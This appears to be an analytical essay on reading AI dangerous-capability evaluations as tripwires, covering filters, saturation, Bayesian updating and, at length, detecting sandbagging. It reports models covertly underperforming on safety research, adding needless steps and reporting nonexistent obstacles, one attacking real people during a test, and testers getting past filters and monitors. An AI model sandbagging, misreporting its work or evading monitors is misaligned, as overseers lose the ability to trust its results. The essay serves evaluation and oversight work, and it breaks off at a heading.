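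A filter can show up as a refusal, a notice that the model has switched, or an entry in the test's logs. Evaluators may have to search for these signs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters also check files and search results that the model reads, so a harmless task can trigger them.

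### Testing with the filters off

AISI tested the model and its filters separately. It measured cyber skill on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, and tested the filters by trying to get around them on Fable 5. Its testers got past the filters with single questions within a few hours, and after about two more days they could sometimes get through several steps of an attack. The first test is the right one for a tripwire or for predicting other risks, while the second helps a watcher judge what an ordinary user could do today.

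With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 still looked no better than Mythos Preview. Both models solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 never completed "Cooling Tower". The safeguards cannot explain this flat result, but two other ordinary causes could. AISI had only early checkpoints of Mythos 5, and the final version was modestly ahead of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. The token limits may also have held the score down, since AISI expected higher limits to improve performance. AISI sensibly drew no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack industrial systems.

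Tests of this kind can be dangerous. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Developers therefore have good reason to restrict who runs such tests, which makes it more important that the few testers with access report their methods fully.

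### What a report must state

Before a low score can count as evidence of low ability, the report should state:

- the highest score a perfect model could get, and how close the best models are to it
- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and whether success was still rising when the model reached them
- the tools and prompts, the number of attempts per task, and how those attempts became one score
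- which filters were active, how many tasks they affected, and which model answered those tasks
- where the failed attempts stopped, and whether they got as far as the skill in question

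## Checking whether a model is holding back

Suppose a model scores low on a tripwire test, and the watcher has already ruled out saturation, an old version, a small budget and filters. Either the model lacks the ability or it is holding back (sandbagging). The argument that it is sandbagging to stay under the tripwire has four premises:

1. The model recognises that it is taking a test.
2. It expects a high score to have consequences that it disfavours, such as new restrictions or a delayed release.
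3. It can lower its score to a level that looks plausible.
4. Nobody catches it.

"Expects" and "disfavours" describe the model's behaviour, so the argument doesn't assume the model has feelings about its score. But the argument works only if all four premises are true, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it about 13% of the time in one set of tests, much more than earlier models did, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Most later figures are higher, though evaluators differ in what they count as awareness.

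The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two sets of figures, both based on the written reasoning of the model OpenAI released on September 3. One set comes from simulated coding work inside OpenAI, and the other from deception tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Anthropic instead had an investigator examine the model's internal states and a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

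| Setting | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's deception tests | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Anthropic's behavioural audits | Claude Opus 5.5: 36% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |

The rows are not comparable with each other, but awareness rose in all three. Astra's rate in Apollo's tests reached 50.6% with more reasoning. Some of this suspicion is misplaced, since signs of it also appeared in 0.76% of the real coding sessions behind OpenAI's simulation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure. In its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time, though considering this possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true.

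These figures come from tests of behaviour, which testers often disguise as ordinary work. Capability tests, such as capture-the-flag exercises and multiple-choice virology quizzes, are rarely disguised. We can therefore assume that a model would recognise most tripwire tests as tests, so the rising figures add little to the case that models sandbag on them. To sandbag, a model would also need some idea that the particular test could trigger a safeguard, but developers publish their frameworks, so it may well have read about the thresholds in training.

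### A reason to score low

Models that recognise a test have mostly tried harder, as most students do in an exam, and recognition alone gives them no reason to do badly. All five models in AISI's study of cheating tried to cheat on its cyber tasks, and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Training rewards success, so holding back would go against a strong learned tendency.

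O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that some models can underperform to appear less dangerous when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that a 2025 study with Apollo Research found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The researchers designed the test situations to simulate future conditions in which scheming might occur, so the results show that models can take covert actions, but not how often they would do so on a real tripwire test.

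Awareness of being tested can also change behaviour for innocent reasons. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made Sonnet 4.5's ethical principles more salient. When it suppressed the internal features linked to this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. For Mythos 5.2, cheema rightly complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the audits, but that choice might have been to take more care, and the audits measured conduct rather than skill.

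In its 2025 trends report, AISI found no spontaneous sandbagging (sandbagging that testers had not asked for). That is good evidence about the models of the time, but the report is a year old, and such findings become less reassuring as models more often suspect they are being tested. Apollo made this point about Astra, which falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra suspected a test so often, and Apollo had so little time (three days), that Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

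Astra did cross a tripwire in cyber, which is better evidence about whether it holds back. OpenAI rated it Critical, the highest level in its framework, which brought stricter controls even on use inside the company. A model that routinely held back at tripwires would probably not have shown that much cyber skill. Astra could still hold back in another domain, but anyone who thinks so has to explain why it didn't in cyber.

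Some invented probabilities show how much the risk of sandbagging depends on motive. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model recognises the test. If it does, there is a 5% chance that it has a motive to score low, then a 60% chance that it can lower its score plausibly, and then a 70% chance that nobody catches it. Multiplying these gives a 1.9% chance of successful sandbagging. If recognition were certain, the result would rise only to 2.1%, but if the chance of a motive were 50%, it would rise to 19%. Evidence that a model has a reason to score low should therefore worry a watcher much more than evidence that models recognise more tests.

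### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

The most important recent evidence about motive is a report OpenAI published on November 4, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length, and a Chinese news article, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives further details. In August, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles. One project, itself a study of sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

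OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. A hidden rubric, or list of required items, measured how much of each task the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

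The researchers next looked for the source of the gap by removing certain runs from the comparison, one group after another:

| Runs removed so far | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also, written decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also, any run with even brief ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 points |

Written decisions to withhold help account for only 0.3 of the six points, so searching Astra's reasoning for an admission would have missed nearly all of the effect. Most of the gap came from runs in which Astra expressed some doubt and then did less, without refusing or writing down a decision. The doubt may not have caused the poor work, because both could be responses to how suspicious a task looked.

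The same pattern appeared in employees' everyday use of Astra. It wrote down a decision to withhold help, without telling the user, in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Ethical doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning for safety work and 2.9% for capabilities work. OpenAI thinks the 0.25% may be a lower bound, which seems right because few of the shortfalls in the experiment came with a written decision.

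Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, had already said in September that he was very worried Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like, as Transformer reported. In November, he noted that OpenAI had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested a simpler explanation, that the model may find these tasks "sketchy" but be reluctant to refuse them openly. The gap also grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which supports his explanation because an overly cautious model would be expected to respond this way.

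Astra may also have learned to hold back during training, without planning to. The gap was close to zero at first and grew to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that OpenAI found an automated grader that, in certain tests, scored quiet withholding higher than an open refusal or a complete answer. A model trained with such a grader could learn to withhold quietly without expecting its score to lead to anything. OpenAI has not established that this grader was the cause. It also traced part of the behaviour to a fine-tuning dataset. The gap disappeared when researchers subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model, but they could not show that the dataset was the whole explanation.

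The experiment shows that Astra underperformed selectively, depending on how OpenAI framed the task. It does not show that Astra hid crossing a tripwire, because neither version of the tasks was a tripwire test. OpenAI also found no evidence in Astra's reasoning that it was trying to conceal its ability or influence decisions about its release. The Russian business outlet Инк reports the same finding. OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down, which remain a possibility to test.

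Mowshowitz is much more alarmed, and calls silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. He is right that the damage doesn't depend on the motive, because researchers may abandon a good method after a model quietly fails to make it work. But the motive matters a great deal when judging a tripwire. A model that avoids suspicious-looking tasks will do so whether or not a threshold is at stake, and will probably do well on a dangerous task that looks harmless. A model that holds back to stay below a threshold would do so on dangerous tasks whether they look suspicious or harmless.

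### Quiet reluctance on a tripwire test

A model's reluctance can spoil a tripwire test even if the model isn't trying to hide its abilities, because questions about dangerous abilities tend to look suspicious. If a tripwire on OpenAI's coding tasks had been set at 13%, Astra would have crossed it under the capabilities framing and stayed below it under the safety framing, even though its underlying ability was the same.

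Evaluators can correct for open refusals. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%) and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to get a cautious upper limit of 54 (90%), which puts Astra over the threshold. If Astra had quietly given wrong answers to those 16 questions instead, there would have been no refusals to count and its score would have stayed at 63%.

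An evaluator could check for this with matched tasks like OpenAI's, writing one version of each task that looks dangerous and one that looks routine, then comparing the scores. A lower score on the dangerous-looking version means that the model is holding back there, for whatever reason, and the higher score is the better estimate of its ability. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Astra's, an evaluator would need about 490 independently scored items under each framing, and more if the model tends to pass or fail items from the same task together. The comparison would also miss a model that held back equally on both versions.

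Without a comparison like this, it is easy to overlook a model underperforming by a few points. AISI ran its own simulations before Astra's release and found no instances of the model sabotaging safety research. That result and OpenAI's can both be correct. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the affected sessions either, and the company noticed the problem only because researchers were using the model for real work. It is therefore worth collecting reports from ordinary users as well as test scores. If a model regularly does something in practice that it fails to do in a test, the test score is too low, even if nobody yet knows why.

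### Lowering a score without getting caught

Current models can lower their test scores when told to. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A score of 69% wouldn't look odd, since a somewhat weaker model could get it without underperforming. On a software engineering test, only Astra underperformed when instructed to, so the ability to underperform on longer practical work seems fairly new, at least among OpenAI's models.

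Until recently there was good reason to think testers would notice a model holding back. In May 2026 Jordan Taylor wrote, as a personal view rather than AISI's, that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, for instance by reading their reasoning or because the systems admit it. Four months later, Astra's system card concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

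OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the undetected sandbagging occurred where OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade its monitors, so the admission is about what the model could do, not what it has done unprompted. It supports the premise that nobody would catch a sandbagging model, but not the premise that the model has a motive to sandbag. It also means that a lack of alarms from the monitors is now only weak evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

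Written reasoning has become a less useful check, partly because models can do more without it. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure may be too high, because some of the problems could have leaked into its training data. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update also raises the concern that the training error exposing Mythos Preview's private reasoning to the reward code may have changed what the model writes there.

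Organisations also test how well detection works. In one exercise, AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A watcher who relies on a detector should ask how well it did in a test like this, and whether the models used were as capable as the one now being tested.

### Scores below chance

One way to check whether a model is holding back is to see whether it scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test. This needs no access to the model's reasoning, and clinicians use the same check on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers will get some right by luck, so someone who gets far fewer right than that must know some of the answers and be avoiding them.

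Take a test of 200 questions with four options each. A guesser has a 1 in 4 chance on each question, so the average score is 200 × 0.25 = 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves the score, is

√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.1

A model that gets 35 right is about 2.4 standard deviations below the average for guessing. Fewer than 1 guesser in 100 would do that badly, so the score suggests that the model is avoiding correct answers. It isn't proof, especially if the evaluator has looked at many scores. Among twelve such tests, the chance that a pure guesser gets 35 or fewer on at least one is about 1 in 12. The choice of questions can also cause a low score. If the writers kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, an honest model may choose the same tempting wrong answers and score below chance.

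The check is much better at confirming sandbagging than at ruling it out. Suppose a model knows 60 of the 200 answers and would guess the rest:

| What it does with the 60 answers it knows | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Gives them all | 95 |
| Picks at random instead | 50 |
| Avoids them all | 35 |

A below-chance score reveals only a model that avoids every answer it knows. A model that picks at random gets the same score as one that knows nothing. A model trying to stay under a tripwire also doesn't need to score near chance. At the 68.9% accuracy that OpenAI's models reached when told to underperform, it would get about 138 of 200 questions right, far above the 50 expected from guessing.

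In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the check on three small open models. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, all twelve scores were still above chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

Two of the three models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the instruction to do worse. Llama followed it by favouring certain positions in the list of answers, choosing option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time, mostly regardless of which answer was right. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points after the instruction. A score near chance therefore doesn't show whether a model is holding back, because it could come from ignorance, random answers or a preference for certain positions.

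Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more specific. They scored as low as 2.4% and 3% in some subjects when told to pick the option they thought least likely to be right. So the principle behind the check is sound, but an instruction to underperform did not produce the behaviour the check is meant to detect. Larger models may respond differently.

Cacioli suggests looking for a shift in the answer positions a model chooses, which would have exposed Llama at once. An evaluator could also shuffle the options and rerun the test. A model that chooses answers by their content should pick the same answer in its new position, while one with a position bias like Llama's will keep choosing the same letters. Models answering normally also have milder position biases, particularly when unsure (Phi chose the last option 19% of the time before any instruction to underperform),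 so the evaluator needs a normal run for comparison.

None of this helps much for cyber tasks. A model that guesses has almost no chance of finding the hidden string in a capture-the-flag exercise, so no score can be meaningfully below chance. Matched framings and evidence from real use are better suited to such tasks.

### A flat biology score in November

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is holding back. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High biology threshold and rose only a little on those for the Critical one. He considers its cyber results a moderate improvement. The model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. He thinks the best explanation is that it sensed it was being tested on biology and was less inclined to do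 well, "whether or not that was a conscious choice."

That explanation fits the scores, but so do several ordinary ones. OpenAI had adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests, which alone could lower biology scores. It had also warned in September that two of its four tests for the High threshold might be saturated. Outside evaluators also disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. If the model had been hiding its biology skill from every evaluator, Sequitur would not have found large improvements. The model might have recognised only some of the tests, but nobody has shown that it did.

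OpenAI could test Mowshowitz's explanation by giving both Astra models matched harmless-looking and suspicious-looking biology tasks, and counting open refusals separately. If GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on the harmless-looking versions and its predecessor did not, he would have a good case that the flat score hides progress. If neither model showed a gap, reluctance would be a poor explanation, and saturation would be the next thing to check. Until someone runs this test, a watcher should record the model's progress in biology as unknown rather than zero, because the two imply different odds of danger.

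## Combining the checks into a judgment about other risks

Each check changes how much a reading in the watched domain should move an estimate of another risk. A watcher can track this by writing the estimate as a probability and updating it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The examples below, of a rising score and a flat one, use invented numbers.

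### When the score rises

Suppose a watcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become dangerous in a second domain, such as biology, within a year. Then the cyber score jumps. To use the jump as evidence, the watcher has to estimate how likely it was if danger in biology is coming (say 80%) and how likely it was if it isn't (say 20%).

In 1,000 hypothetical situations of this kind, danger is coming in 200, and the cyber score jumps in 160 of those. The score also jumps in 160 of the 800 situations where no danger is coming. Half of the 320 jumps therefore come before danger, so a jump raises the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 50%.

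If developers are training heavily on code, the cyber score is likely to jump whatever happens in biology. Suppose the chance of a jump is now 90% if danger in biology is coming and 70% if it isn't. The score then jumps in 180 of the 200 dangerous situations and in 560 of the 800 others. Only 180 of those 740 jumps come before danger, so a jump raises the estimated chance of danger from 20% to just 24%. The jump may be as large as before, and the cyber skill as real, but it is now almost no evidence about biology.

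The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the danger is real ÷ chance of the reading if it isn't)

The prior odds here are 1 to 4. The ratio in brackets is 4 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second. Training emphasis lowers the ratio mainly by raising its denominator, much as it flattens the line in the slope model. Score inflation has the same effect, but a fresh test removes most of the inflation, so training emphasis remains the main source of doubt.

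### When the score stays flat

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test for it gives a flat score to 10% of models with the ability and 95% of models without it. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the ability, and 10 of those get a flat score. So do 855 of the other 900. A model with a flat score therefore has about a 1.2% chance of having the ability (10 out of 865).

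If 30% of capable models also hold back without anyone noticing, 30 of the 100 get flat scores for that reason. The test misses another 7 of the remaining 70. Now 37 of the 892 flat scores come from capable models, so a model with a flat score has a 4.1% chance of being capable.

| Reading | Starting estimate | If the reading is sound | With the added problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in cyber | 20% | 50% | 24%, with heavy training on code |
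| Flat score | 10% | 1.2% | 4.1%, with undetected holding back |

The main doubt about a rise is how often the score would jump when no danger is coming, because that causes false alarms. With a flat score, danger can be missed, so the main doubt is how often the score would stay flat when the ability is present. In both examples the added problem pulls the estimate back towards its starting point, but the possible error is much larger for the flat score. If the jump were worthless as evidence, a watcher who trusted it would report 50% instead of 20%, which is two and a half times too high. If every capable model held back, a watcher who trusted the flat score would report 1.2% instead of about 10%, which is about eight times too low.

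People are also more likely to discover a false alarm than a missed warning, because a jump in cyber scores gives them a reason to test biology directly and a flat score doesn't. The direct test may then show that the alarm was wrong.

Repeating the same kind of test reduces chance errors but does little about a cause that affects every test, such as models holding back. Suppose a second test also reads flat, with the same error rates as the first and independent errors. If no capable models hold back, the remaining chance of a dangerous ability falls from 1.2% to 0.1%. If the same 30% of capable models hold back on both tests, it falls only from 4.1% to 3.6%.

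### The inputs nobody knows well

Some of these inputs are measurable. An evaluator can run a test on older models that plainly lack an ability and count how often it shows no sign of it. The ordinary miss rate is harder to measure because few models are already known to have the dangerous ability. The starting probability is harder still. Very few models have crossed a tripwire in any domain, so there is little data for estimating how often a second domain follows the first.

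When risk scores in the watched domain rise, the hardest input to estimate is the chance that they would jump without a wider increase in danger. That chance depends on how much the developer trained the model on code and cyber tasks, which developers rarely publish.

For a flat score, it is the rate of undetected deliberate underperformance. Experiments can measure only part of it. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show how often a model would underperform without being told to. The 30% in the example could be 1%, and no published experiment rules out either figure.

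### Astra's ratings

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber is a good test case for these checks, because the company rated two other domains at the same time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. A model is Critical in cyber if it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

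In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, two days before release. The table compares Astra's ratings with OpenAI's ratings for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and the November ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports them.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
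|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | High |

In September, only the cyber rating changed. But each rating has so few levels that a model can improve a great deal without changing its rating, so the scores behind the ratings are more informative.

OpenAI rated each category on its own tests and did not present the cyber rating as a forecast of the others. Anyone using it that way has to make the prediction themselves. Reasonable predictions are that a model will reach Critical in biology within a year and that one will reach High in AI self-improvement.

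### Whether the cyber skill was real

Astra was better at exploiting software flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its most striking score was poor evidence of this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses old flaws in Chrome's software, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

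Other tests gave similar results. Irregular, the outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

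Irregular's result is awkward because the definition of Critical is about hardened targets, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. OpenAI's experts did see them, in a set-up that allowed up to 64 agents to work together, which could account for the difference. People could reasonably disagree about whether Astra belongs just above or just below the line, but it is much harder to argue that its cyber skill hadn't risen.

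### Whether training on code moved cyber early

The system card says that OpenAI trained Astra on diverse data and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, but neither the card nor the rest of the public record gives the share of that training spent on code or cyber. Comparing Astra's cyber score with its general score would help a little, but it can't detect an emphasis that every developer shares.

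The biology results offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI has four tests for the Critical level, in which a model must predict the outcome of real experiments. The table shows the three for which the card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On some of them, OpenAI ran two versions of Astra, including one it had trained not to refuse, and the table gives the better score.

| What the model predicts | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
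|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells package properly | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well some bat viruses enter mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Two scores barely moved and one rose. The score for the virus shells was still somewhat below the threshold, and the other two were still well below it. Astra missed the threshold on the fourth test too. Some scores jumped on the easier tests for the High level, but OpenAI, which counts refusals as correct, attributes most of that to Astra refusing more questions.

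SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, also got mixed results. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one knowledge test and clearly worse on another, but it set a record on a virology test. It also did better at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That last task is largely programming, so a model whose coding had improved more than its biology would probably gain there and stall on some of the others, roughly as Astra did.

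This makes training emphasis a plausible explanation for the cyber jump, but not a proven one, because something else may have kept the biology scores low.

### Whether the biology scores were too low

Open refusals are a poor explanation for the results on the Critical tests. The version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored slightly higher on the bat virus test (0.45 against 0.42) and lower on the protein test (0.35 against 0.40). Saturation is a problem for two of the High tests but not obviously for the Critical ones, although even a perfect model might score well below 1 on those because experimental data are noisy.

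A more serious doubt is whether the tests brought out everything the model can do. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound and accepts that longer runs or further training could bring out more capability, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

On a protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick out working designs from groups of five, of which exactly one worked. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and both versions of Astra scored 0.0%. Choosing one design at random would find the right one a fifth of the time, so ignorance alone doesn't easily explain a zero. Astra may have been avoiding right answers, but there is a more mundane possibility. OpenAI didn't tell the model how many designs worked, and a model that named several each time, or none, could fail every question under strict scoring. OpenAI stresses a different flaw in the test. Some interim versions of the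 model worked out that there was a single right answer from the name of an environment variable, a named setting they could read during the test. That would raise scores, so it doesn't explain the zero.

It is unclear whether Astra was holding back in biology. Its Critical rating in cyber is evidence that it doesn't generally hide dangerous abilities. But OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably, and that limitation applies to biology too. The card also reports no comparison between Astra's performance on biology tasks that look dangerous and its performance on matched tasks that look harmless.

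### What the cyber rating said about biology

Suppose, again using an invented number, that the chance of a model reaching Critical in biology within a year is 20%. If heavy training on code made a cyber jump likely whether or not that happens, Astra's cyber rating raises the chance only to roughly 24%.

The watcher can then add the biology results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scores this far below the thresholds would occur 30% of the time if a Critical model were less than a year away and 90% of the time if it weren't. The odds fall by a factor of three, and the estimate drops to about 10%. This assumes that the cyber and biology results are independent once we know whether a Critical model is less than a year away, which is only roughly true. A watcher who had ignored training emphasis would have gone from 20% to 50%, and then to 25%.

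The direct evidence on biology, despite its faults, therefore changes the estimate more than the cyber rating does, and in the opposite direction. This is a good argument for testing the other domain when there is a jump in the watched one, and then giving the most weight to the results of those tests.

### What it said about AI self-improvement

The case for a link is much stronger here, since most of the tests involve programming. They include finding bugs in failed research experiments, writing fast code for OpenAI's chips and speeding up the training of a small language model. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both debugging and speeding up training. It scored 78% on the debugging test, which uses 41 bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI thinks debugging skill may be an early sign of wider research ability, but 78% was below its threshold for High. The score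 may be slightly low, because the test includes six tasks on auditing models for misalignment, and OpenAI later found that Astra underperformed on safety research.

The "below High" rating did not mean that the threshold was far away. Within days of the rating, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents were logging 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, though they still did little high-level planning. The announcement is consistent with the rating, because an automated intern can be very useful without meeting the High threshold. But someone who looked only at the rating would have missed how much of the work agents were already doing.

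GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement in November, eleven weeks after Astra's release. Mowshowitz calls its improvement at training a small language model a huge jump. The prediction about self-improvement therefore came true well within its one-year window, while biology stayed at High.

We would expect this if coding skill carries over to AI research much more than to biology. But this is a single case, and a watcher could have predicted it without looking at cyber, since the self-improvement scores were already rising in September.

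### Are these probabilities too precise?

One objection is that numbers like 24% look like measurements when they are calculated from guesses. If someone copies "24%" into a briefing, people may later forget that the 70% used to calculate it was made up.

The objection is right about single figures. If the starting estimate for a rise could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the ratio from 1.3 to 4, the answer ranges from about 12% to 63%. A watcher who reports 24% without that range overstates what they know. OpenAI's thresholds have a similar weakness. For three of its four Critical biology tests, the system card says setting a threshold was difficult, and the thresholds are based partly on a survey of 14 experts.

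But a judgment made without numbers still relies on guesses. Someone who says "cyber has jumped, so biology is now a serious worry" is assuming that a jump in cyber would be unlikely if biology weren't a serious worry. A calculation makes that unstated assumption explicit, so a critic can dispute it.

A wide range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose preparing a safeguard costs a tenth as much as the loss it would fully prevent. Preparing it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. The entire range from 12% to 63% is above that, so the watcher can decide without first settling the argument about training on code. If the safeguard cost a third as much as the loss, the argument would matter, because 24% is below the new threshold of about 33% and 50% is above it. The watcher could then ask the developer how much of the model's training went into code.

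The objection is strongest for models that hold back undetected, where even a range is hard to defend. Stating that result conditionally is more honest. The remaining risk is 1.2% if no capable models hold back, and 4.1% if 30% do. Anyone who relies on the lower figure then has to explain why they think holding back is rare.

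## Setting up a watch whose signal lasts longer

Developers and models will react to any watch that matters, but its designer can choose what to measure, who sees the tests and what evidence to count besides scores. The table lists five choices and how well each protects against test targeting, training emphasis and sandbagging.

| Choice | Test targeting | Training emphasis | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
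| Watch several domains | Little help | Helps if developers have different reasons to train each one | Helps if the model holds back in only some of them |
| Keep tests private and replace them | Helps most | No help | Little help |
| Ask developers what they trained on | Some help | Helps most, if the answers are honest | No help |
| Add an unusual test | Helps while nobody trains for it | Helps | Some help |
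| Count events | Helps | No help | Helps if the model works normally outside tests |

### Several domains with different customers

If the watch covers both cyber and domains that developers train models in for other reasons, such as medicinal chemistry for drug companies, a single training emphasis is less likely to change every score.

Averaging four domains could raise the slope in the earlier model. With a variance of 1 for general capability, 2 for training emphasis and 0.25 for noise, the slope for predicting another risk from one domain was 0.31. Averaging four domains divides the variance from noise by four. It also divides the variance from emphasis by four, but only if developers decide independently how much to train each domain.

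| What the watcher uses | Slope | Other risk predicted by a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | 0.31 | 0.9 points |
| Four domains, separate emphases | 0.64 | 1.9 points |
| Four domains, one shared emphasis | 0.33 | 1.0 points |

Watching four domains is hardly better than watching one if all four share the same emphasis in training. For example, the same training method can raise scores in cyber, software engineering and mathematics together, because programs can check answers in all three. They are still a tempting set to watch because Epoch AI already publishes an index for each. A shared emphasis would also produce high correlations between domains, so such correlations don't show that the domains are independent evidence.

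The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, show what a wider watch would have picked up in September 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out what software does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| AutomationBench: professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| MedChemBench: medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench: life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

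Someone watching only the first test would not have known that scores on the last two barely moved. The tests cover ordinary science, not weapons, and OpenAI chose which results to publish, so they are only a rough guide to biological danger. A wider watch also costs more, particularly where people have to do the grading. A dangerous jump in one domain can be hard to see in an average, so the watcher still needs the separate cyber score to judge the risk of cyberattacks.

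### Private tests

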